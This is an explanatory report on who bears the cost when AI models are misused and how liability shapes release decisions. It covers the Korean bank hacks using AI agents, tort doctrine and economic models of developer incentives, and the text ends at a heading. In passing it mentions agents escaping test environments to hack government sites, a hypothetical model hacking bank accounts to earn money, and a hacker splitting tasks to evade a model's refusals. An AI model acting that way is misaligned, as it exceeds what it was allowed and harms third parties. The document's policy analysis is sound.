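# Who Pays When AI Models Are Misused, and How Liability Affects Their Release

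## What misuse is, and who could pay for it

Misuse is harm that a user deliberately causes with an AI model. Fraudsters have used AI to impersonate executives on video calls, and hackers have used it to break into banks and online shops. The victim usually has no relationship with the developer, the company that trained the model and decided how to release it. Liability law governs when one party must pay for another's loss. It may get victims their money back, and it may give developers a financial reason to release models with stronger safeguards, or to fewer people at first.

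### The attacks on Korean banks

On September 30, 2026, news broke that someone had hacked several South Korean banks. The attack on Shinhan Bank exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. On October 6, Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that at least 68,000 people at seven institutions were affected. By October 14, the financial regulator's total was 16 firms and about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

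Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from a report by the security company CrowdStrike, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points. ARTEX works autonomously but relies on a language model, and the attacker mainly used V4.1-Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the attacker also used GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6.

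The attacker is the obvious person to pay, but a week after the news broke, the police did not know who the attacker was. CrowdStrike thought it was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In one session, the attacker had asked for help with a security researcher's résumé, first entering a birth date that would make the person 19 and then an age of 26, so the résumé may not help identify the attacker. Police had 28 IP addresses, but Lee reports that most of them were used only to hide the attacker's tracks.

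So the banks took on the loss. Shinhan's president apologised on October 1 and promised to compensate customers in full for any loss from the leak, according to 임 (2026), in *신한은행, 2만5000명 정보 유출…정상혁 "피해 전액 보상"*. A week later, nobody had yet lost money to phone scams or identity theft, and the customers preparing to sue wanted damages for the distress the leak had caused, according to 이데일리's *신한은행 개인정보유출 피해 고객, 집단 손배소 추진* (2026). Korean law makes such lawsuits easier by letting victims of a data leak claim statutory damages without proving the amount of their loss, as 조 (2026) explains in *은행권 '해킹 피해'에 집단소송 움직임…1인당 배상액 얼마나*.

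Taxpayers paid too, through the police investigation. The financial authorities also sent inspectors to Shinhan, issued a consumer alert and began the month-long anti-fraud effort described in Jun (2026), *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*.

None of these costs fell on the companies whose models the attacker used, and it isn't obvious that they should have. Regulators who reviewed 555 financial firms found security deficiencies at 130 of them, so some of the blame plausibly lies with the banks. The attacker also had access to at least three models, and might still have succeeded if any one of them had been unavailable.

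### Misuse, malfunction and escaped tests

The law distinguishes between a criminal using an AI agent (a model that plans and acts through software tools) to break into a bank's systems and the agent breaking in on its own, though the difference may not matter to the bank. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) uses three hypothetical cases to separate the possibilities.

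In their case of misuse, a company releases a model without checking carefully how people could abuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. In their case of malfunction, a user asks a model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The remaining case involves no outside user. Researchers testing a model prompt it to write a worm, and the worm escapes from the laboratory. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) mentions similar real incidents, in which agents that major AI companies let loose by accident hacked their way out of test environments and into government websites. Lawsuits over a developer's own agents raise different questions from lawsuits over misuse, because no criminal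 used the model to cause the harm.

Whether something is misuse depends on the user's intention, however little of the work the user does. The Claims Journal article focuses on a Chinese-speaking hacker who wrote fewer than 100 characters of instructions and left the rest to AI agents. The agents tried more than 1,200 websites and got into over 100 of them, including sites belonging to the farm-equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. This was misuse because the hacker wanted the break-ins, even though the agents found the weaknesses themselves. In at least one case, the route they took impressed the researcher who was watching, a man with nearly three decades in the field.

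The distinction already matters in draft legislation. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 would make developers liable for certain wrongs that their AI systems commit, even if the victim can't identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Weil, who helped design the bill, explains in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that it applies only if neither the user nor any business that modified the model intended the wrong or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill would therefore cover phishing that a model starts on its own initiative, but not phishing that a criminal asks it to do.

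### Who could pay

The user is the first person to hold liable, both in law and in most people's sense of fairness. But users who commit crimes hide, often in another country, and AI has made doing harm cost far less than repairing it. The hacker who got into more than 100 company sites spent roughly $5,000 on model usage, or about $50 per site. At that price, an attacker may have too little money to be worth suing.

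A business or a lone programmer may also have built something on top of the model. Examples are ARTEX and Cairn, the free problem-solving platform used in the $50 break-ins. Cairn's author wrote on X that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks". Such builders know more than the model's developer about what their product is for, but they usually have much less money. Van der Merwe and colleagues add cloud providers, people who retrain models for new purposes, and even chip manufacturers to the list of possible defendants.

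The developer has money, knows the model best and can add safeguards that protect everyone at once, but it is hard to connect the developer to a particular loss. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, if a criminal uses a model to help steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. The Korean banks were unusually lucky because a security company found the attacker's infrastructure and published the names of the models. They would still have to work out how much of the damage to attribute to each model.

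If nobody else pays, the victim does, without any need for a court ruling or a contract. There may be several layers of victims. For example, the hacker who attacked the Korean banks wronged both the banks and their customers, and the customers then blamed the banks.

Some victims are insured. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes a claim that the insurer Coalition handled in 2026. An employee joined a video call with what looked like the chief executive of the parent company, who wanted help with a secret acquisition in Asia. The employee signed a forged confidentiality agreement, checked the payment details with a fake law firm, and sent $190,000 to an account in Hong Kong. Insurers have to recover what they pay on such claims through premiums, so everyone who buys cover shares the cost. The company behind the AI pays nothing unless the insurer seeks to recover the money from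 it.

Last comes the taxpayer, who funds the police and sometimes a rescue.

### Externalities and torts

Economists call harm an externality when it falls on people other than those who choose the activity that causes it. Pollution is the usual example, and Weil argues that AI harm to third parties, meaning victims who have no contract with the developer or the user, works the same way. The developer collects revenue and its users get a useful tool, while third parties bear part of the harm. Dissatisfied customers can demand a refund or switch to a competitor, but third parties have no such leverage, so the market gives developers too little reason to protect them.

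A small case from California shows how a customer's leverage can help him recover money. Jason Weitzman, a technology entrepreneur, found hundreds of euros in fraudulent gift-card purchases and blamed a third-party add-on to Claude. *East Bay Man Says His Bank Account Was Hacked Via Claude Add-On* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied responsibility but agreed to reimburse him after journalists asked about the case. Publicity probably explains much of Anthropic's decision. But Weitzman also had an account with the company and a complaint it could look up, which is more than Shinhan's customers had with DeepSeek.

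Strangers can turn to tort law instead. A tort is a civil wrong that lets the injured person sue for money. They don't need a contract, because in the American system that van der Merwe and colleagues describe, everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The ordinary rule is negligence, under which defendants pay only if they failed to take that care. Strict liability makes them pay for the harm they caused even if they were careful. Suppose a developer has installed every safeguard that a reasonable company would, and a criminal gets past them and uses the model to rob a bank. The developer would owe the bank nothing under negligence, but could owe it the whole loss under strict liability if the court accepts that the developer, as well as the criminal, caused it.

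The internalised share, λ (lambda), is the amount a developer expects to pay as a fraction of the expected harm from misuse. A λ of 0 means that the developer bears none of that harm, and 1 means that it bears all of it. If victims identify the model in one case out of five, and courts award them full damages in half of those cases, lawsuits contribute only 0.1 to λ. Fines, lost customers or higher insurance premiums can add to it. A fine raises λ without giving the victim anything, so a rule can be good at influencing developers and bad at compensating victims, or the other way round.

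### Forms of release

A developer can influence misuse most directly through how it releases a model. With a hosted model, users send requests to servers that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, tighten the safeguards later or cut someone off.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that such a release cannot be undone. People can copy the files indefinitely and, with a little further training, remove the safeguards. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military projects even though the licence prohibited it. Open release also benefits researchers, as well as small firms that could never train a large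 model themselves.

Early access means that the developer first gives the model to selected defenders, such as security teams at banks and software companies, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before the general public, including criminals, can use the model. The developer normally hosts the model at first, because it can't keep a file within a chosen group for long once copies are circulating.

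### A numerical example

Suppose a developer can release a new model to everyone with basic protections, release it to everyone with strong safeguards, or keep the strong safeguards and also give defenders early access. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Release | Developer earns | Expected harm to third parties | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 300 | 200 | 100 |
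| Safeguarded | 260 | 80 | 180 |
| Early access | 230 | 20 | 210 |

Earnings here are profits before the developer pays for any harm. Expected harm is the probability-weighted average across possible outcomes, counting only harm that would not have occurred without the release. If criminals could do the same damage with a competitor's model, that damage doesn't belong in the table. Net social value is earnings minus expected harm, and early access has the most.

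The developer, however, maximises its earnings minus λ times the harm, rather than net social value. This comes to 300 − 200λ for basic release, 260 − 80λ for safeguarded release and 230 − 20λ for early access. Moving from basic to safeguarded release costs the developer 40 in earnings and prevents 120 of harm, so it is worthwhile for the developer once λ exceeds 40/120, or 1/3. Adding early access costs another 30 and prevents another 60 of harm, so it is worthwhile once λ exceeds 30/60, or 1/2. The developer therefore chooses basic release if λ is below 1/3, safeguarded release if λ is between 1/3 and 1/2, and early access if λ is above 1/2. At exactly 1/3 or 1/2, it is indifferent between the two neighbouring options.

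| λ | Basic | Safeguarded | Early access | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 280 | 252 | 228 | Basic |
| 0.4 | 220 | 228 | 222 | Safeguarded |
| 0.6 | 180 | 212 | 218 | Early access |

At the λ of 0.1 from the lawsuit illustration, the developer chooses basic release and expects to pay 20 for harm. Other people bear the remaining 180, and society ends up 110 worse off than it would have been with early access. λ only has to exceed 1/2 for the developer to make the best choice, although at 0.6 others still bear 8 of the remaining 20 of harm.

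The example simplifies by giving all three releases the same λ. A hosted model may keep records that help a victim prove a case, while a downloaded one may leave none. The example also ignores benefits that the developer can't charge for. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that, because of such benefits, liability could discourage releases that do strangers more good than harm. If basic release brought the public more than 110 in free benefits that the other two did not, it would become the best option in the table, and a high λ would push the developer away from it.

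Given these figures, the developer's choice depends entirely on λ. Court judgments, angry customers and insurers' prices can all raise λ, some of them without a lawsuit.

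## How much of the harm developers bear without being sued

Misuse can cost a developer money even if nobody sues. Customers may leave, investors may sell their shares, and a large buyer may demand better safeguards. Economists and computer scientists have studied these pressures for more than 20 years in the software industry, where hackers exploit vendors' products but contracts mostly exempt the vendors from paying for the damage.

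### Why markets produce too little security

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure computers at least as much on perverse incentives as on weak technology. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will cover the loss.

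A comparison of a few countries can't rule out other explanations, but it fits Anderson's first premise, that the people who could best prevent an attack are often not the people who suffer from it. He took another example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers took over many ordinary computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson wrote that a computer's owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect it but was unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian wanted to charge the operators of the networks the traffic came from, because they could press their users to install protection or supply it themselves. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it doesn't commit the crime but can act on all its users at once.

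The next premise is that buyers can't judge security. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, customers who can't tell whether software is secure won't pay extra for security, so vendors have little reason to provide it. Anderson and Moore add that often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is.

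The last premise is that entering a market early is profitable. A software platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching away from it is hard, so the first vendor to attract many users may keep them for years. Anderson therefore thought that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in many markets. Strict security can also deter the outside programmers a new platform needs, because it makes their work harder.

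The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developers, too, risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. The parallel with software is imperfect because copying software costs almost nothing, while running a model costs money on every request. An early lead is also worth less if customers can easily switch models.

Buyers' inability to judge a model's safeguards matters less when the victims are strangers. A company choosing a model for its call centre wouldn't pay extra for safeguards against bank hacking even if it could measure them perfectly, because the benefit would go to the banks. Better security ratings could therefore help the market protect buyers but do little for anyone else.

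### The vendor's share of the loss

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) described the same problem in *Information Security and Externalities*. A vendor compares the cost of making software secure, such as extra developers and a later launch, with its own costs from insecure software, such as repairs, bad press and lost sales, but leaves out the costs to everyone else. Schneier concluded that companies found it cheaper to put up with occasional bad press than to design security in from the start.

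Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, wrote the vendor's side of this comparison as a formula:

Cost to vendor = cost of the fix + λ × losses of the software's users

Arora and co-authors used the same trade-off in a 2010 model of how vendors respond to flaws, in which a vendor minimises the cost of a fix plus a fraction λ of its customers' losses. Suppose releasing a fix one day sooner would cost the vendor an extra *c* and save its customers *s*. Society is better off with the earlier fix whenever *s* is greater than *c*, but the vendor will hurry only if λ*s* is greater than *c*. If λ is 0.1, the vendor will release the fix a day sooner only if doing so saves customers more than ten times what it costs the vendor.

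In Telang and Wattal's view, λ depends on how willing users are to punish the vendor, how strong the competition is and what kind of flaw is involved. Their example of lost sales was Microsoft's Internet Explorer, whose many flaws were driving users to competitors such as Firefox. Nearly 8 million people downloaded Firefox between September and November 2004. Reputation matters partly because competitors attack it. The security company ISS, for example, announced a flaw in a rival's firewall just before the rival met with investors. Contracts can also raise λ, because a large customer can negotiate compensation in advance or refuse to renew.

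### When the victim is a stranger

Strangers have no subscription or contract with the developer, so their losses don't add directly to λ through lost sales or contract claims.

In a comment under Schneier's essay, a reader named Peter Pearson objected to calling customers' own losses an externality. He wrote that if he bought insecure software because he wanted animated dancing pigs in his office memos, the trouble it caused other people was an external cost, but the trouble it caused him was not. This distinction is also why evidence about angry software customers is of little use for understanding the position of strangers, who didn't choose the software.

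Damage to a developer's reputation can still make it bear some of the harm, but only if someone traces the crime to a particular model and publicises it, and the developer's customers care enough to leave. The Korean bank attacks met more of these conditions than usual because CrowdStrike named the models. Even so, a company that used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash for its own work lost nothing in the attacks, so it had no financial reason to switch.

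Since misuse can hurt customers as well as strangers, λ is a weighted average:

λ = *s* × λ<sub>customers</sub> + (1 − *s*) × λ<sub>strangers</sub>

Here *s* is the fraction of the losses that falls on customers. Suppose *s* is a tenth, and the developer bears 60% of customers' losses through refunds and cancelled subscriptions but only 2% of third parties' losses through bad press. Then λ is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.078, and more than three-quarters of it comes from customers' losses. The developer in the running example adds safeguards when λ reaches 1/3. With *s* still at a tenth, a developer that bore all of its customers' losses would also have to bear about 26% of third parties' losses to reach that point. In the running example all the victims are third parties, so λ would be 0.02, and the developer would expect to bear 4 of the 200 in harm from a basic release.

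Competition between models can weaken the incentive further. Anderson and Moore compare computer security to the defence of a medieval city, where each family guards one stretch of the wall and attackers get in where the laziest family is on guard. A criminal can likewise pick the model with the weakest safeguards, so a cautious developer may give up revenue and prevent little harm. This is less of a problem if the developer's model can do something no other available model can.

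Bad publicity may not hurt developers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others. News that criminals used a model to break into a hundred companies is embarrassing for its developer, but it is also evidence to potential customers that the model is good with computers.

### What flaws did to software makers' share prices

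Telang and Wattal tested whether investors punish vendors for insecure products. They collected 146 announcements of security flaws from January 1999 to May 2004, using newspapers, news services and CERT, an organisation that publishes warnings about flaws. The announcements concerned 18 publicly traded vendors, and more than 40% of the announcements were about Microsoft. They left out announcements that coincided with events such as mergers, which could also have moved the share price.

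Their method, called an event study, compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return that investors would normally have expected. For each announcement, they used 160 earlier trading days to estimate how the vendor's shares moved with the Nasdaq market. They then calculated the abnormal return, *AR*:

*AR* = *R* − (α + β*R*<sub>m</sub>)

*R* is the share's actual return, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the market's, and α and β describe their usual relationship. For example, if α is zero and β is 1.2, a 1% rise in the market should come with a 1.2% rise in the share. If the share rises only 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.7%.

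On the day of an announcement, the average abnormal return was −0.63%, which corresponded to a loss of about $0.86 billion in market value. The result didn't depend on a few disasters. About 64% of the abnormal returns were negative, and the average was still −0.53% after Telang and Wattal removed the highest and lowest tenths. It became less clear over longer periods:

| Trading days after the announcement | Cumulative abnormal return | p-value |
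|---|---|---|
| Same day only | −0.63% | 0.01 |
| Through day 1 | −0.65% | 0.07 |
| Through day 2 | −0.47% | 0.35 |
| Through day 5 | −0.25% | 0.70 |
| Through day 10 | −0.80% | 0.36 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the announcements had no effect. Longer periods include more unrelated news, so the high p-values don't prove that the shares recovered. But it remains possible that shareholders' losses lasted little more than a day.

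Vendors lost about 0.8 percentage points more when they had no patch (a software fix) ready at the announcement, and they had one ready only 24% of the time. Combining these figures with the overall average, and ignoring the other factors in the regression, suggests that the loss was close to zero when a patch was ready. Investors also reacted more strongly to severe flaws and to those that could let intruders steal information or take control of a system. They reacted no more strongly when an outsider found the flaw than when the vendor did.

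The patch result makes sense if investors were mainly worried about customers, who could protect themselves by installing the patch. Telang and Wattal attribute the falls to the cost of repairs and the expected loss of dissatisfied customers, and neither requires investors to care about third parties. The results are not enough to calculate λ, because the study covers announcements of flaws, many of which may never have led to an attack, and has no figure for the victims' losses to compare with the fall in market value. It also measures how shareholders reacted, and managers may have responded differently.

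### Developers that sell through other companies

Many developers sell access to their models to businesses that build products for the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one developer serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency faces the embarrassment or the fine. The developer pays nothing directly, but it has some reason to invest in safety because agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model.

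The developer moves first by deciding how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, the firms decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

where *n* is the amount of safety data the developer uses and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. More data reduces the part of the cost that depends on *b*, at a rate set by β, but the part labelled *a* remains even with perfect training.

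The developer may underinvest in safety training because it pays for all of its own training but shares the benefit with the firms when they negotiate fees. If the firms pay for access by subscription and also do some safety training of their own, the developer invests φ<sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup> times the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit, where φ measures the developer's bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both 1/2, the developer does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

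Making the developer liable doesn't necessarily increase safety investment. In an appendix, Tsoy considers a regulator that moves part of the existing accident costs from the firms to the developer, assuming that firms pay for each use of the model. The developer raises its fees to cover the costs, and the firms can afford the higher fees because their own costs have fallen. Safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same.

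The result changes if the liability is new, meaning the developer must pay for harm that nobody in the supply chain paid for before. Each accident avoided then saves the developer more money, which encourages investment in safety, but the business also becomes less profitable, which discourages that investment. Investment in safety rises if safety training can prevent most of the new costs, and may fall if it can't.

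When misuse harms strangers, developers mostly don't bear the harm unless they are held liable. If a criminal uses a travel agency's chatbot to help steal a pensioner's savings, the agency normally doesn't repay her, so the fees it pays the developer don't reflect her loss. Making the developer pay would change its incentives, even if the developer passed some of the cost on to agencies. Without such liability, Tsoy's comparison probably understates the problem, because the level of safety that maximises the industry's profit doesn't account for her loss either.

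Another limitation is that the model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, accidents increase in proportion to use and become steadily less likely with more safety data. That may be a reasonable description of bad advice from chatbots, or even of small scams, but it doesn't fit a rare attack in which one user does enormous damage with a modest number of requests. The developer in the model also can't choose who gets access to its AI, although restricting access may be a developer's best protection against such an attack.

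### Other pressures on developers

Developers do more to prevent misuse than one would expect if λ were close to zero and they cared only about money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Some of the people running these companies presumably don't want to help criminals, regardless of profit. Developers may also be responding to pressure from people other than victims.

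The prospect of regulation is one source of pressure. Telang and Wattal say that liability lawmakers might impose in the future can raise λ. Kahn (2026) reported in October, in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, that this prospect is becoming more realistic for AI. A developer that expects a scandal to lead to a strict law has a reason to prevent the scandal, even if the victims could never sue.

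But fear of regulation may also encourage safeguards that only look good. Anderson was scathing about the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying secure products in which vendors paid for their own evaluations and could shop around for the evaluator that asked the fewest questions. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases, and the scheme hadn't proved satisfactory in any of them.

Large business customers may pressure developers more reliably because some of them are also potential victims. A bank that spends millions on a developer's models could threaten to leave if criminals keep using those models to attack banks. Other banks would benefit too, and the industry would have some of the leverage that an individual stranger lacks. But this pressure would most help industries that buy a lot of AI, and many business customers will care more about the safety of their own data than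 about misuse by others.

Employees can object to a risky release or resign, and a developer's best researchers may be hard to replace. But employees who own shares in the company may have a financial reason to support the release. Anderson noted that many businesses gave stock options to more and more employees in the 1990s to align their interests with the company's, but that this wasn't enough to make security managers prudent. Shares give employees a financial reason to worry about misuse only to the extent that it lowers the share price.

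It is hard to tell whether developers lose market value when their models are misused. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* into types of AI risk, including malicious use, and tests whether shares that are more sensitive to each type of news earn different returns. The results vary by type. For misinformation, the most sensitive shares earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points more per month than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. But heavy coverage of misinformation tended to coincide with greater attention from policymakers and clearer regulation, so investors may have been reacting more to policy than to harm. The paper also measures how sensitive shares are to a whole category of news, not how much a developer loses after a particular crime.

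Companies' public filings give investors little help in estimating the cost of AI misuse. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* criticizes the filings' descriptions of AI risks as generic and finds that they reveal little about how often incidents happen or how bad they are. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, cites a February 2025 annual report in which a company warned that AI problems could cause "reputational harm and increased liability exposure". The company had added violations of the right of publicity, which protects people against commercial use of their name or likeness, to its list of AI risks, but the study classed the revision as unspecific.

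There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 that developers have lost customers or market value because of misuse. Anthropic reimbursed Weitzman, but he was a customer, and he had lost only hundreds of euros. *The AI Casualty Ledger* (Tripathi, 2026) reports that the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt, but presents this as part of AI's wider economic disruption, alongside the troubles of Getty Images and job cuts at Wipro. Without evidence about its cause, the bankruptcy should not be counted as a punishment for misuse. To repeat Telang and Wattal's study for AI misuse, researchers would need a set of crimes publicly linked to particular models, as well as developers whose share prices depend heavily on those models.

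A scandal may also hurt developers that had nothing to do with it. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues that the public treats AI as a single category, so one company's failure damages trust in the others. Most of his examples are products that let down their own users, such as chatbots that invent facts, but a widely reported crime committed with AI could plausibly have the same effect. This gives the whole industry a reason to prevent misuse, and careful developers a reason to pressure careless ones.

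When damage to reputation is shared across the industry, each developer has a weaker reason to prevent misuse than if it bore all the damage itself. If a scandal harms five developers equally, the one that caused it bears only a fifth of the damage to the industry's reputation. Anderson used the example of a village common, where a peasant who adds another sheep gets almost all the benefit while everyone shares the damage to the grass.

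## When the law blames a developer for a user's crime

In the United States, strangers harmed by misuse would usually sue the developer for negligence. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In 2024, Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung wrote that there was little or no case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. By September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users and other people (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026).

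### What a victim has to prove

A negligence claim has four parts, and the victim must prove all of them to win. She must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is a kind that courts award money for.

The general duty of reasonable care covers physical injury and property damage. The duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or distress is much narrower, and fraud and data theft mostly cause those kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose carelessness leads its own AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. Under existing negligence law, the consumer has no claim against the developer or anyone else. A pensioner who loses her savings to a criminal using the same model would presumably have no negligence claim either.

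Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty for developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This would help the victim of an agent that lies to get money. It might not help if the model only drafted an ordinary-looking letter that was used in a fraud, because a human secretary who typed the letter without knowing about the fraud would commit no crime.

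A court decides whether the developer breached its duty by comparing the developer's precautions with those a reasonable company would have taken. Breaking a safety law or falling short of industry standards is strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, while complying with regulations usually isn't a complete defence. The victim may still struggle to find out what precautions the developer took. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes letting juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. But misuse often involves no malfunction, because a model that helps someone who claims to be a security tester find weaknesses in a website is doing what its developer intended.

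The victim must then show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. She has to show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the criminal, not just that he used the model. She will probably lose if he could have done the same thing with a competitor's model.

A victim normally has to prove only on the balance of probabilities that the missing safeguard would have prevented the crime, which can leave the developer liable to every victim or to none. Suppose the safeguard would have prevented 40 out of 100 similar break-ins, but nobody can tell which 40. Each victim has only a 40% chance of being one of them, so all 100 lose and the developer pays nothing. If the safeguard would have prevented 60, all 100 could win.

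The last requirement is damage. A hospital can show this with the bill for replacing its ruined equipment. Someone whose income and loan limit leaked but who lost no money would find a negligence suit much harder than a claim for statutory damages like those Korean law offers.

### When a crime breaks the chain

Courts also ask whether the developer's carelessness is closely enough connected to the harm. They traditionally treated a criminal's free choice as a new cause that relieved earlier wrongdoers of responsibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which someone else's misuse relieves the defendant of responsibility only if it was unforeseeable.

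Holding a defendant liable for someone else's crime makes sense when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that fits useless locks can't escape liability by pointing out that the burglar chose to steal, because the locks were there to keep burglars out. Similarly, a developer whose model will help anyone attack a hospital can't easily claim to be surprised when someone uses it to do so. The law may also hold people liable for handing something dangerous to a person they should know is likely to misuse it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence could cover carelessly entrusting someone with a dangerous model, even if the model has no defect.

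Developers have made foreseeability easier to prove by warning the public about their own products. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. That report would make it harder for OpenAI to argue in court that it could not have foreseen such an attack. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect plaintiffs' lawyers to read such warnings to juries and possibly use them to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. They also expect developers to respond that the warnings and their efforts to protect users show that they took the danger seriously.

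Liability depends heavily on how specifically the developer had to foresee the crime. Anyone can foresee that some user will plan a shooting with a chatbot, but predicting which user, and where, is much harder. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and say that judges sometimes use the concept to reject claims they consider unfair or undesirable. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, apart from any statutory immunity. Since each state has its own tort law, victims of the same AI-assisted crime could win in one state and lose in another.

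### Three misuse claims

A man asks a chatbot to write friendly messages from a lonely widower and uses them to persuade a retired teacher to send him $30,000. If she sues the developer, her main problem is that she lost only money, and the developer probably had no duty to prevent that. The man's free choice to commit fraud is a smaller obstacle, because fraud is easy to foresee. Proving a breach would also be difficult, because a chatbot that refused such requests would turn away novelists and actual widowers. The man could also have written the messages himself, so she may struggle to show that the chatbot caused her loss.

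Her case would be stronger if he had told the chatbot about the scam and left it to run the whole thing, answering hundreds of victims at once. He could hardly have done that alone, and the chatbot would have acted enough like a human accomplice to fit the duty Ramakrishnan proposes. She would still probably lose under existing law.

A hacker tells a hosted model that he has permission to test a hospital's systems. When the model refuses some of his requests, he gets around its safeguards by dividing the job into steps that look harmless. He shuts down the hospital's computers, and a patient suffers brain damage because doctors can't see her scans.

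The patient has a much better case than the teacher because she suffered a physical injury. The developer would struggle to call the hacking unforeseeable when it had built safeguards to prevent it. But the hacker's success doesn't prove those safeguards were unreasonable, since even a careful developer can't stop every trick. A jury would want to know whether the developer had seen this trick before and whether its competitors' models would have caught it.

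The outcome could depend on the developer's records of what the hacker asked for and what he got. If the company's monitoring system had flagged his account a week earlier and nobody acted, the patient could argue that closing the account would have prevented the attack. The developer would probably blame the hospital's poor security as well as the hacker. A California law that Ramakrishnan cites stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but it doesn't stop them from blaming others.

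Someone downloads an open-weight model, retrains it to remove the safeguards and posts the new version online. A stranger uses it to sabotage a water-treatment plant, and people who drink the water fall ill.

These victims also suffered physical injuries, but they can't blame the developer for failing to monitor the attacker, because it had no way to do so. They would have to argue that releasing the weights was careless, perhaps because the developer never tested what the model could do without its safeguards. Ramakrishnan favours negligence partly because courts can consider a release's benefits to outsiders, so the developer could point in its defence to the researchers and small firms that use the model for free.

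Two people made free choices between the release and the poisoning. Both choices may have been foreseeable, since the removal of safeguards is a well-known risk of open release. Causation is probably the bigger obstacle. The attacker ran the model on his own computer, so the developer has no records of what he did. Unless police seize that computer, the victims may never learn which model he used. He could perhaps also have used another open-weight model instead.

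### Product or service

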